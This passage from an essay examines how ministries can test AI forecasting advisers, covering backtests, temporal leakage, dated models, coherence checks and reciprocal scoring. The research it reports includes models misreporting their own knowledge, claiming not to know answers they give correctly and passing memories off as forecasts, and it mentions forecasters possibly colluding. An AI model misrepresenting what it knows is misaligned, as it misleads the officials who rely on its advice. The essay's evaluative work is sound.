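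The short-range questions would have to resemble the ministry's question in other ways too. A minister who wants to know what will happen if the government builds the northern line is asking for a conditional forecast. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blogger Scott Alexander that, about a year before they spoke, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). They expected gradual improvement, and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters in November 2026. The institute is working on a new test.

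Finally, the patterns the adviser has learned would have to hold for ten years. Patterns that forecasters had learned recently failed to hold for AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI went on to solve one. A single miss at 5 per cent is weak evidence, but he describes it as part of a run of underestimates. Skill at forecasting elections and share prices had not prevented these errors. By the time a railway planned in 2026 opens, AI may have changed the economy in ways that old construction data do not reflect.

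There is little direct evidence on whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. Tetlock's specialists kept their lead for 25 years on one subject but had no lead on the other. Bernard and Schoenegger's experienced forecasters were skilled on other questions but did not consistently beat simple benchmarks when predicting long-run effects.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting further evidence since 2022, when it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about catastrophic risks to humanity. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on those questions. Researchers can now check whether the people who have been right so far expect a different future from the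 rest, though it is too early to tell who is right about that future. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such subjects because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

A ministry can at least measure how quickly its adviser's advantage fades. It could ask for forecasts of construction prices one month, six months, one year and two years ahead, and compare each with a simple extrapolation of the past trend. Suppose the adviser's error is 40 per cent smaller than the extrapolation's at one month, 25 per cent at one year and 5 per cent at two. The ministry would then have no reason to prefer the adviser's figure at ten years. If the advantage instead stayed at 40 per cent for two years, that would be modest evidence in the adviser's favour, though a slowly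 growing error about the trend could still be too small to detect.

The short-range record is more useful for the parts of a long project whose results arrive soon. Before the northern line opens, the adviser will forecast the ground survey's results, the date of planning permission and the lowest construction bid. The ministry can score those forecasts within a year or two, while it can still change the route or cancel the line.

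## Testing AI advisers on past decisions

A supervisor can run a backtest instead of waiting for the northern line to open. This means giving the adviser an old decision and the papers officials had at the time. A backtest can take an afternoon, but it is fair only if the adviser knows no more about the result than those officials did.

### Eight models and a cancelled missile

*Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026) describes a test of this kind at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Last gave eight AI models the planning papers for the Joint Common Missile, which the US Army and Navy wanted for three types of helicopter and a fighter jet. In 2004 the armed services approved a plan to deliver every feature on every aircraft from the start, then cancelled the programme six months later. Its 2015 successor began with a simpler targeting system, an existing warhead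 and motor, and only two of the helicopters.

The papers contained two sets of estimates. The programme itself planned for 48 months of development and a price of $108,000 to $120,000 per missile. The Pentagon's independent estimators, working from similar past programmes, expected 72 to 144 months and $153,000 per missile. The models therefore had an outside view and a risk assessment that rated the whole system medium to high.

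Each model answered the same questions 30 times, each in a new session. The prompt instructed the model to act as the programme's manager, use only the papers, and assume that nobody yet knew the outcome. For comparison, Last used a survey published in 2020 by one of his advisers, Robert Mortlock, in which 31 military and civilian acquisition professionals had answered the same questions.

| Who answered | Single step | Two steps | Three steps |
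|---|---|---|---|
| 31 professionals | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| Seven AI models, 210 runs | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 runs | 21 | 9 | 0 |

96 per cent of the AI runs chose the single-step plan, while 77 per cent of the people chose to develop the missile in stages. The reasoning versions of OpenAI's and Google's models chose the same plan as the standard versions.

Last measured the diversity of the answers with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share choosing each option. With three options, it ranges from zero when everyone agrees to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 when all three are equally popular. The professionals scored 1.54, or 97 per cent of the maximum. The combined AI runs scored 0.23, or 15 per cent, and seven of the eight models scored zero. A minister who asked one of those seven models 30 times would have received the same recommendation each time, and might have mistaken the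 repetition for confirmation.

### Optimism, anchoring and the model that differed

Last also checked the answers for combinations of choices that he defined as signs of bias. One of these biases was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a prominent starting number.

| Sign of bias | What counted as showing it | People | AI runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | The programme's schedule and cost, with no mention of the independent estimate or the risks as a reason | 45% | 96% |
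| Anchoring | The programme's schedule and lowest cost, with no adjustment | 42% | 91% |
| Planning fallacy | The programme's schedule, despite rating risk or technical readiness as very important, and ignoring the independent estimate | 39% | 88% |
| Avoiding trade-offs | Every feature on every aircraft, with no extra time or money | 55% | 96% |
| Confirmation bias | Only reasons that supported the chosen plan | 32% | 88% |

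Some of these figures cannot be right. The definitions of optimism and avoiding trade-offs both require the 48-month schedule, which only 219 of the 240 AI runs used, so neither AI figure can exceed 91 per cent. The human figures are even less reliable, because Last had only the total for each answer, not each person's answers. If 42 per cent of people chose the programme's schedule and 55 per cent chose its cost, the share who chose both could be anywhere from zero to 42 per cent. Elsewhere, Last gives the share who chose the programme's schedule as 57 per cent rather than 42.

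The simple totals are better evidence. Seven models used the programme's own schedule and cost figures in all 210 runs, while the people split fairly evenly between those and the independent figures.

Last argues that the models followed the majority of the papers, since most of them, including the requirements and the funding plan, supported the programme's figures and only one estimate contradicted them. This is plausible, and it would be worrying for a ministry, because a promoter's business case for a railway is just as lopsided. But Last didn't test it. The prompt cast each model as the programme's manager, and the approved requirements made every feature mandatory, so the models may have been acting as promoters or following instructions. A ministry could test these explanations by running the case again with the model cast as an outside reviewer, and again with the independent estimate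 placed first.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently, choosing the independent estimators' longer schedule in 15 of its 21 single-step runs and leaving the fighter jet for later in all nine of its two-step runs. On Last's overall scale of 5 to 15 for answer quality, Sonnet averaged 11.5 and the other seven models averaged 7.3, while he put the professionals at roughly 10.3. Claude Opus 4.6, made by the same company, never departed from the programme's figures. Last suggests that the models' size and design explain the difference, but a comparison of two models cannot establish that. A supervisor who finds that one model behaves well should not assume the same of its developer's other models.

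*Enhancing Decision Accuracy in DoD Acquisition* (Ellis, 2026), another student project at the same school, proposes using AI to assemble reference classes of past defence programmes, which would put more of the outside view into the papers.

### How much one missile can show

Last's significance tests treat the 240 runs as independent, but they are repeated answers from eight models to one prompt about one programme. When a model gives the same answer 30 times, the last 29 add no information about how it would handle a different weapon or a railway. The eight models also learned from much of the same text. The study provides good evidence that these models favoured the programme's plan in this case, but little about how often AI advisers do so in general.

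The comparison with people is also uneven because the professionals, unlike the models, had discussed the benefits of developing weapons in stages as part of their course before answering. Most of the professionals chose staged development, but none proposed the plan that the successor programme adopted.

The independent estimate that contradicted the single-step plan at the time is a better reason to doubt it than the later cancellation. The programme ended long before anyone could learn whether development would take 48 months or 144, and governments sometimes cancel sound programmes because they need the money elsewhere. The successor did reach the armed forces, but its first version was a less ambitious missile. Judging the 2004 plan by its cancellation risks the same outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in their students.

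Hindsight also complicates the test, because the prompt named the missile and the models may have read about its cancellation during training. If they had recommended stages, nobody could have told whether the advice came from good judgement or from training data about the outcome. They recommended the cancelled plan, so hindsight probably did not help them, although they could have been repeating accounts of what the armed services originally approved. A poor result in a backtest is therefore usually more informative than a good one.

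### How later knowledge gets into a backtest

Temporal leakage occurs when a forecaster in a backtest receives information from after the forecast date, which inflates its score. The most obvious route is the model's training text, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several others.

A forecaster tested on past events can sometimes infer the answer from the question itself. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given that question in a 2025 test can work out that the answer is no, because the testers already know the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test set and at least 10 per cent in another.

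Search tools can also leak later information. Websites change old pages without changing the date on them, so a search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page about a Nobel Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can leak information even when the pages have not changed. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Similarly, a search for 2012 articles about a railway might rank first the one that mentions the tunnel that later flooded.

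Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that these flaws inflated any published result. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tried to measure the leakage. They split each model's stated reasons into separate claims, checked when each claim first became public, and estimated how far each one moved the forecast. If three claims moved a forecast by 10, 5 and 5 points, and only the first became public after the forecast date, the leakage would be 50 per cent.

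In one study, three models answered 2,769 questions. Of these, 827 concerned events after the models' training text ended, so the models could not have memorised the results. On these questions, leakage of later information was below 1 per cent when the models had no search tool, but rose to 17–19 per cent when they had a date-limited one. A second check that removed claims that were too recent reduced it to 3–4 per cent. A ministry running a backtest should therefore give the adviser a fixed set of old documents instead of a date-limited search.

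This measure can detect leakage only in the reasons a model gives. A model that has memorized a railway's final cost could present that figure as a forecast and support it with sound evidence from 2012.

### Models that know more than they admit

Testers have tried asking models what they know, or telling them to answer as if it were an earlier date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested both methods on 2,226 facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026, such as monthly inflation and share prices. Each question offered three or four possible answers, and the models could say whether they knew the answer or were guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Random guessing would score about 27 per cent on the remaining questions.

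GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, but claimed to know the answer to only 38 per cent of the full set. When it said it did not know, it was still right 61 per cent of the time. For example, it said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then gave the correct price, $55.51, as a guess.

When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a date just before each event, the share of answers it claimed to know fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. The instruction made the model describe its memories as predictions. Last's instruction to assume that the missile's outcome was unknown resembles this one, so it probably could not have removed any hindsight either.

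Models can also be wrong about when their knowledge ends. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing on questions about events after mid-2021. It still claimed to know many of the answers for events up to early 2023. GPT-5 was right about its cutoff, though wrong about many individual facts. Its knowledge and its claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, as its developer had stated.

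These were precise, widely published figures, and a model may remember less about the final cost of a regional railway. But *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a vague memory can greatly improve a score. Suppose an adviser with no memory of the outcome would forecast an 80 per cent chance that a line will stay within budget, and the line goes over. Its Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64. If a faint memory of bad news pulls the forecast halfway towards the truth, to 40 per cent, the score improves to 0.4² = 0.16, which cuts the penalty by three-quarters.

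In general, let H be the honest forecast, Y the result coded 0 or 1, and w the fraction of the distance that memory pulls the forecast. The new forecast is (1 − w)H + wY, which leaves an error of (1 − w)(H − Y). The Brier score therefore improves by

(H − Y)² × w(2 − w).

The first factor is largest when the result was a surprise, so leakage exaggerates an adviser's skill most in cases like Edinburgh's tram. These are the cases a ministry would most like an adviser to anticipate.

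Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of a model on the same documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that one copy's documents stated the results. The two copies scored about the same on questions whose results those documents did not mention. A single document stating the result improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 such documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions, which was less than the formula had predicted, and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

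### Why the usual check fails

Auditors often suspect leakage, meaning that a model has memorised the answers, when it scores much better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using only events after each model's cutoff, which the model could not have memorised. Four of the five still scored significantly better on the earlier events. A model's training data is more informative about the world just after its cutoff than about the world a year later, and this produces the same pattern as leakage.

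Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and results alone cannot show whether a model did well through skill or through leakage, meaning it had already seen the answers. Adding more questions does not help. The auditor needs something from outside the backtest, such as a similar model that could not have seen the answers, or a precise cutoff date at which to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. Zhang and Stadie used forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the events, and found such a drop of 0.078 on the Brier scale for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious, but their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

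A sudden drop is much harder to find with railways. The GPT-5.5 result used 60 questions from the three months before the cutoff and 339 from the three months after, and few countries open 60 railways in three months. A railway's result also becomes known gradually, through years of news about delays and rising costs. Lines that open just before and just after the cutoff are therefore almost equally contaminated, and there may be no drop to find.

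### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models in *DATEDGPT*, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers selected web pages by the date an archive copied them, which excludes later edits.

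They also had to teach the models to follow instructions. Ordinary teaching examples are full of recent knowledge, so they had a current AI model turn each year's web pages into about 60,000 questions and answers, using only words from the page and simple connecting words. Another current model had chosen the suitable pages. That choice could still let in a little later knowledge, as a modern search ranking does, because a recently trained model may favour pages about subjects that later became important.

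To test for leakage, Yan and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from different years, and found a clear change at the model's training cutoff. They also estimated how much hindsight improved predictions by having the models judge whether each of 61,290 headlines about companies was good or bad for the share price. Models trained on text from the period being tested predicted the next day's returns significantly better than models that were not.

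He, Lv and colleagues (2025) made an earlier series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 (*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*). They used GPT-4.1 to remove teaching examples that contained anything a person could not have known before 2000, which left about 425,000 examples. To test for leakage, they asked each model to complete a list of US presidents. No model correctly named a president elected after its cutoff.

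That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models also got 16 of 83 answers wrong for elections they should have known about. The 2016 model, for example, named Martin Luther King as the winner of that year's election. A model that makes such mistakes might fail to name a future president even if some later text had slipped into its training. Qian and colleagues had similar trouble with several small dated models, including some from both series. The models' accuracy was close to guessing before and after their cutoffs, so the test could not confirm where their knowledge ended.

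These models are also weak at ordinary tasks. On MMLU, an exam with four choices per question, the DatedGPT models scored between 23 and 24 per cent in the results Yan and colleagues highlight, which is no better than guessing. Point-in-time models with four billion parameters did no better. An automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT-Instruct's written answers to those of a small chat model from 2024 between 13 and 17 per cent of the time. According to He and colleagues, this is mainly because the chat model was trained on about 31 times as much text.

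### A ten-year backtest for railways

Suppose a ministry wants to test an adviser on railways approved in 2012. It should include every line approved that year and ask questions that it can now answer for all of them. For example, it could ask whether each line opened by the end of 2022 within its approved budget, at constant prices. If the government cancelled the line or is still building it, the answer is no. If the ministry asked only about final costs, it would have to leave those lines out, and the adviser could infer that every line in the test had eventually opened.

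The adviser should be given the business case, drawings and risk assessment as they stood on the day of approval. Norway's Concept programme collects such documents, but British departments have probably discarded theirs. The ministry also needs a simple forecast from the same date for comparison. For a British line approved in 2012, this forecast would use the 2004 uplifts. Using the 2020 uplifts would give it an unfair advantage, because they are based on results that nobody had collected in 2012. An adviser trained on the 2020 figures has a similar advantage, even if it has memorised nothing about any particular line.

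The ministry should test advisers on lines from several approval years, such as 2000, 2006 and 2012, and distrust an adviser that does well in only one of them. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can do well by betting on a single event that affects many questions, such as an election. Similarly, an adviser that always expects construction prices to soar would look highly skilled on lines approved just before a boom. Even with several years, lines approved in the same year will share many shocks, so a hundred lines may provide only as much information as 17 independent ones, as calculated earlier.

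The ministry then has to account for what the adviser learned about past projects in training. Removing the names of places and companies would help, but a model could probably still identify a railway tunnel under a particular strait from its length and budget. Asking the model whether it recognises the project is unreliable, because GPT-5 often responded that it didn't know things it could answer.

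A better test would borrow the multiple-choice method of Qian and colleagues. The ministry could offer four possible final costs for each line, such as £2.27 billion, £2.31 billion, £2.35 billion and £2.39 billion, with the true one in a random position. A forecaster using only the original papers could not tell which of such close figures was right. Over 40 lines, a model choosing at random should get about ten right and has less than a 3 per cent chance of getting 16 or more, so a score that high would be good evidence that it has memorised the results. A lower score would not rule that out, because a model may have learned that a line was a disaster without memorising its exact cost.

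A dated model would avoid these problems, but few have a cutoff old enough. As of December 2026, only the three or four oldest DatedGPT models have cutoffs at least ten years old. ChronoGPT-Instruct goes back to 1999 and could cover all three approval years. Models in both series would struggle to process a business case hundreds of pages long, let alone detect that its schedule conflicts with an independent estimate.

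For that reason, a small dated model's score reveals little about a leading model. If the small model does badly, it most likely could not interpret the papers, which a leading model might be able to do. If it does well, it may have found a simple pattern, such as that longer tunnels overrun more, and a leading model could still use the promoter's figures instead, as seven of the eight did with the missile. Comparing an early and a late model from the same small series would show how much hindsight helps a model of that size, but would probably understate the effect in a leading model, which has memorized far more.

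Training a large dated model would be expensive. Yan and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on A100 chips to train each of their models. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 77 × 100 = 7,700 times as much, or some 15 million hours, for a single cutoff year. The developer would also have to find that much usable text from before the cutoff.

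Keeping existing leading models would be much cheaper. A model whose training text ended in 2026 cannot have been trained on what happened to railways between then and 2036. If its developer preserves an unchanged copy, a ministry could test it in 2036 on every line approved in 2026, including lines nobody had thought to ask about at the time. The model would be outdated by then, but still a far better stand-in for its successors than one with 1.3 billion parameters.

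## Checking an adviser's answers against one another

A backtest on old railways is hard to trust because the adviser may already know how they turned out. A supervisor can instead ask the adviser many questions about the northern line and check whether the answers agree. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, whether or not it is accurate. The supervisor can check for coherence without waiting for any outcome.

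### Two bets that cannot lose

Suppose a supervisor asks about the line's cost in two separate sessions. The adviser gives a 30 per cent chance that it will cost more than £1 billion and a 40 per cent chance that it will cost more than £1.2 billion. Every line that costs more than £1.2 billion also costs more than £1 billion, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

An adviser willing to bet at its own odds would sell, for 30p, a ticket that pays £1 if the cost exceeds £1 billion. It would also buy, for 40p, a ticket that pays £1 if the cost exceeds £1.2 billion. A supervisor who takes the other side of both bets gains at least 10p, whatever the cost turns out to be.

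| Final cost | Supervisor collects | Supervisor pays out | Profit including the initial 10p |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion or less | £0 | £0 | £0.10 |
| Between £1 billion and £1.2 billion | £1 | £0 | £1.10 |
| More than £1.2 billion | £1 | £1 | £0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a finite set of probabilities exactly when no single probability distribution agrees with all of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out how useful it is that the theorem works in both directions. If no Dutch book exists against an adviser's answers, those answers will also pass every other test of the rules of probability.

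### Fifteen models and their share-price forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for Dutch books against 15 AI models. They picked 100 pairs of a share and a date in late 2025, and gave each model the share's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. The models then forecast whether the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in a combination of them, such as "above zero". Four ranges give 14 such events, excluding the impossible and the certain ones. The researchers asked each question in a separate session.

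In one case, a model gave 40.00 per cent to a small fall, 38.33 per cent to a small rise and 81.67 per cent to either one. The separate chances add up to only 78.33 per cent. With 14 events, contradictions can be much harder to spot, so Andrews and Sarkar used a linear programme, a standard method of finding the best choice under simple constraints. It looks for the stakes b that maximise the profit in the worst outcome:

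maximise the smallest value, over all outcomes j, of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The stakes can total only £1, so the railway example gives a guaranteed profit of 5p, with 50p on each ticket. The same figure gives the smallest change that would make the railway forecasts coherent. The adviser has to move at least one of them by 5 percentage points or more, for example by changing both to 35 per cent.

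The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2p per £1 for GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, and 20p for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), although some models' training data may have included the share prices.

Questions that linked several events produced more contradictions. When the researchers added questions about pairs of shares, such as whether both would rise sharply, the guaranteed profit rose by about 0.24p. Adding questions can never lower this measure, so they also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were related. Answers about the closely related events were less coherent. A railway's cost, opening date and passenger numbers are similarly linked, so an adviser that answers sensibly about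 each one may still contradict itself when asked about combinations.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases raising incoherence about tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made a significant difference. One of the largest increases came when the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but mentioned a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. If such a remark pulls every answer towards 70 per cent, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to more than 100 per cent. A minister who mentions a hunch while asking about the northern line could distort the advice in the same way.

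Repeating a question would have revealed little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one message, its incoherence almost disappeared. A minister who wants usable figures should therefore ask related questions together, while a supervisor looking for faults should ask them in separate sessions.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found average guaranteed profits of 0.8p, 0.7p and 0.8p. Incoherence was higher than for next-day returns, but did not grow between two years and ten. Each question was about the return on a single distant day, so the model did not have to work out how uncertainty builds up over a decade, as it would for a railway forecast.

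### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Much of this work grew out of *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which proposed looking for broken logical rules when people cannot judge a model's answers directly. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into ten checks on forecasts. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent. Another is that a conditional forecast must fit the forecast that both events happen. If the northern line has a 60 per cent chance of approval, and a 50 per cent chance of opening by 2036 if approved, the chance of both must be 30 per cent.

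Researchers tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions with known answers drawn from forecasting platforms and news articles. A forecaster failed a check if its answers contradicted each other at least as badly as giving an event a 50 per cent chance and its opposite a 60 per cent chance. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time, failed more than half of the checks that compared an event with its opposite.

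The researchers then compared the size of each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger contradictions were less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| One conditional forecast | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A chain of two conditional forecasts | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

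Consistency tracked accuracy overall, but the simplest check didn't help predict accuracy on the news questions. With ten checks and so few forecasters, the highest correlations are probably partly luck. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Models' error rates on the MMLU exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the figures for all ten checks.

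Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Improving accuracy may instead improve consistency, since OpenForecaster became more consistent after training on outcomes, although consistency was not part of its reward.

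A forecaster can also pass many of the checks without knowing anything. One that always answers 50 per cent passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5. A supervisor with time for only a few checks should therefore include conditional ones, which also correlated most strongly with accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues published another 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. Once those events are over, researchers can test whether consistency also correlates with accuracy in forecasts made several years ahead.

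### Correcting the contradictions

The simplest repair is to replace the forecasts with the nearest coherent set. In the railway example, both forecasts become 35 per cent, and the average Brier score improves whatever the line costs.

| Final cost | Score for 30% and 40% | Score for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| £1 billion or less | 0.1250 | 0.1225 |
| Between £1 billion and £1.2 billion | 0.3250 | 0.2725 |
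| More than £1.2 billion | 0.4250 | 0.4225 |

This kind of repair never worsens the average score across the linked forecasts, but the gain can be tiny, and an individual forecast can get worse. If the line costs £900 million, the score for the £1 billion question alone worsens from 0.09 to 0.1225. The repair splits the difference regardless of which forecast had better evidence behind it.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use the forecaster's reasons to decide what to change in its forecasts. For each question, one AI model writes several related questions, such as its opposite and versions with higher or lower thresholds. GPT-5.1, with a search tool, forecasts each of them and gives its reasons. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and reasons and produces a new probability for each question. Yuan and colleagues trained this model on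 past questions, with penalties for inaccuracy, inconsistency and moving too far from the original forecast.

They tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. It lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3 per cent, and cut each of three measures of inconsistency by more than 80 per cent. They also compared the full method with versions that had parts removed and with simpler methods. The last column below covers contradictions between thresholds, like the one in the railway example.

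| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in threshold contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −83% |
| Without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −37% |
| With ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −50% |
| Without the forecaster's reasons | −2.7% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

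Most of the accuracy gain seems to have come from training a model to weigh several sets of reasons, and very little from consistency. The method was about as accurate without the inconsistency penalty or the related questions, and its advantage over a plain average of ten forecasts could be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues are right that no alternative matched it on both accuracy and consistency. But GPT-5.1 became less accurate when they simply told it to remove the contradictions, so a ministry should not assume that more consistent forecasts are more accurate.

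The smaller model also needed outcomes for its training, and all of its test questions resolved within months. It may have learned which reasons matter in a short-range forecast, and those could be the wrong ones for a railway.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

A supervisor can also compare an adviser's answers with other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes this as a way to reward forecasts that nobody can score for decades, if ever. An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and honestly can best predict its median by estimating the truth.

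The method depends on each adviser expecting the others to do careful work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if all three give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all give a lazy answer of zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and that careful work leads to 500 million, they have to do it too in order to win.

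Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore evidence that the other group probably lacks. An engineer who had seen an unpublished ground survey for the northern line might earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information, so that the other group is likely to find the same evidence.

In the first experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed to come closest to the answers of 17 superforecasters, and a third had only a random prize draw. On the main measure, the people predicting the superforecasters were about as accurate as those predicting the truth, and both groups were more accurate than the third. On a measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the people predicting the truth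 did slightly better than those predicting the superforecasters.

This is good evidence that the reward can encourage effort on short-range questions. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the participants were predicting people more skilled than themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting their equals would have. It also warns that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

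The second experiment, in the summer of 2020, used two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each. They forecast US Covid-19 deaths, first without any sudden change of policy and then under 13 policies or combinations, such as a mask mandate. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast without a sudden policy change was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021.

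Nobody can check the policy forecasts directly, because the country did not adopt each policy in turn. Later research agreed with some of the rankings but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger and colleagues) nonetheless recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range questions.

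### When the models share a mistake

Two copies of an AI model could earn excellent reciprocal scores without any skill, because each could predict the other by giving its own answer. The seven models that always chose the single-step missile plan would also have predicted one another perfectly.

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on a large collection of tests. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. The rate was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and it rose with the models' accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the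 questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent.

Suppose two advisers each accept 20 per cent of the false claims they see. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8.8 per cent, so checking one adviser against the other misses more than twice as many mistakes as it would if their errors were independent.

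A second adviser from a different family of models may help less than a ministry hopes, and its accuracy matters at least as much as its family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs from 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another kind of classifier that share rose slightly.

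Gorbett and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts on pairs of opposite claims. If two models each accept both a claim and its opposite, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the error stays hidden. On three of the datasets, typically between 8 and 37 per cent of what two models' written answers agreed on was false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2 to 11 per cent false.

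### Five per cent for every project

The adviser in the earlier example gives every project a 95 per cent chance of staying within budget, and so a 5 per cent chance of a cost overrun. For any two projects, it gives a 0.25 per cent chance that both will run over and a 9.75 per cent chance that at least one will. These are the probabilities that would result from rolling a 20-sided die for each project and counting a one as an overrun. They all fit one probability distribution, so de Finetti's theorem guarantees that no Dutch book can be made against the adviser.

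In Flyvbjerg's 2002 study, 86 per cent of projects had cost overruns. At that rate, an adviser that consistently calls overruns unlikely could be far less accurate than one that contradicts itself.

| Stated chance of an overrun | Stated chance of no overrun | Guaranteed profit per £1 | Expected Brier score for the overrun forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0p | 0.78 |
| 50% | 50% | 0p | 0.25 |
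| 85% | 25% | 5p | 0.12 |

Reciprocal scoring would not expose the 5 per cent adviser if the other group consisted of similar models. A panel of people who knew the record of past projects would, but only because they brought in outside evidence.

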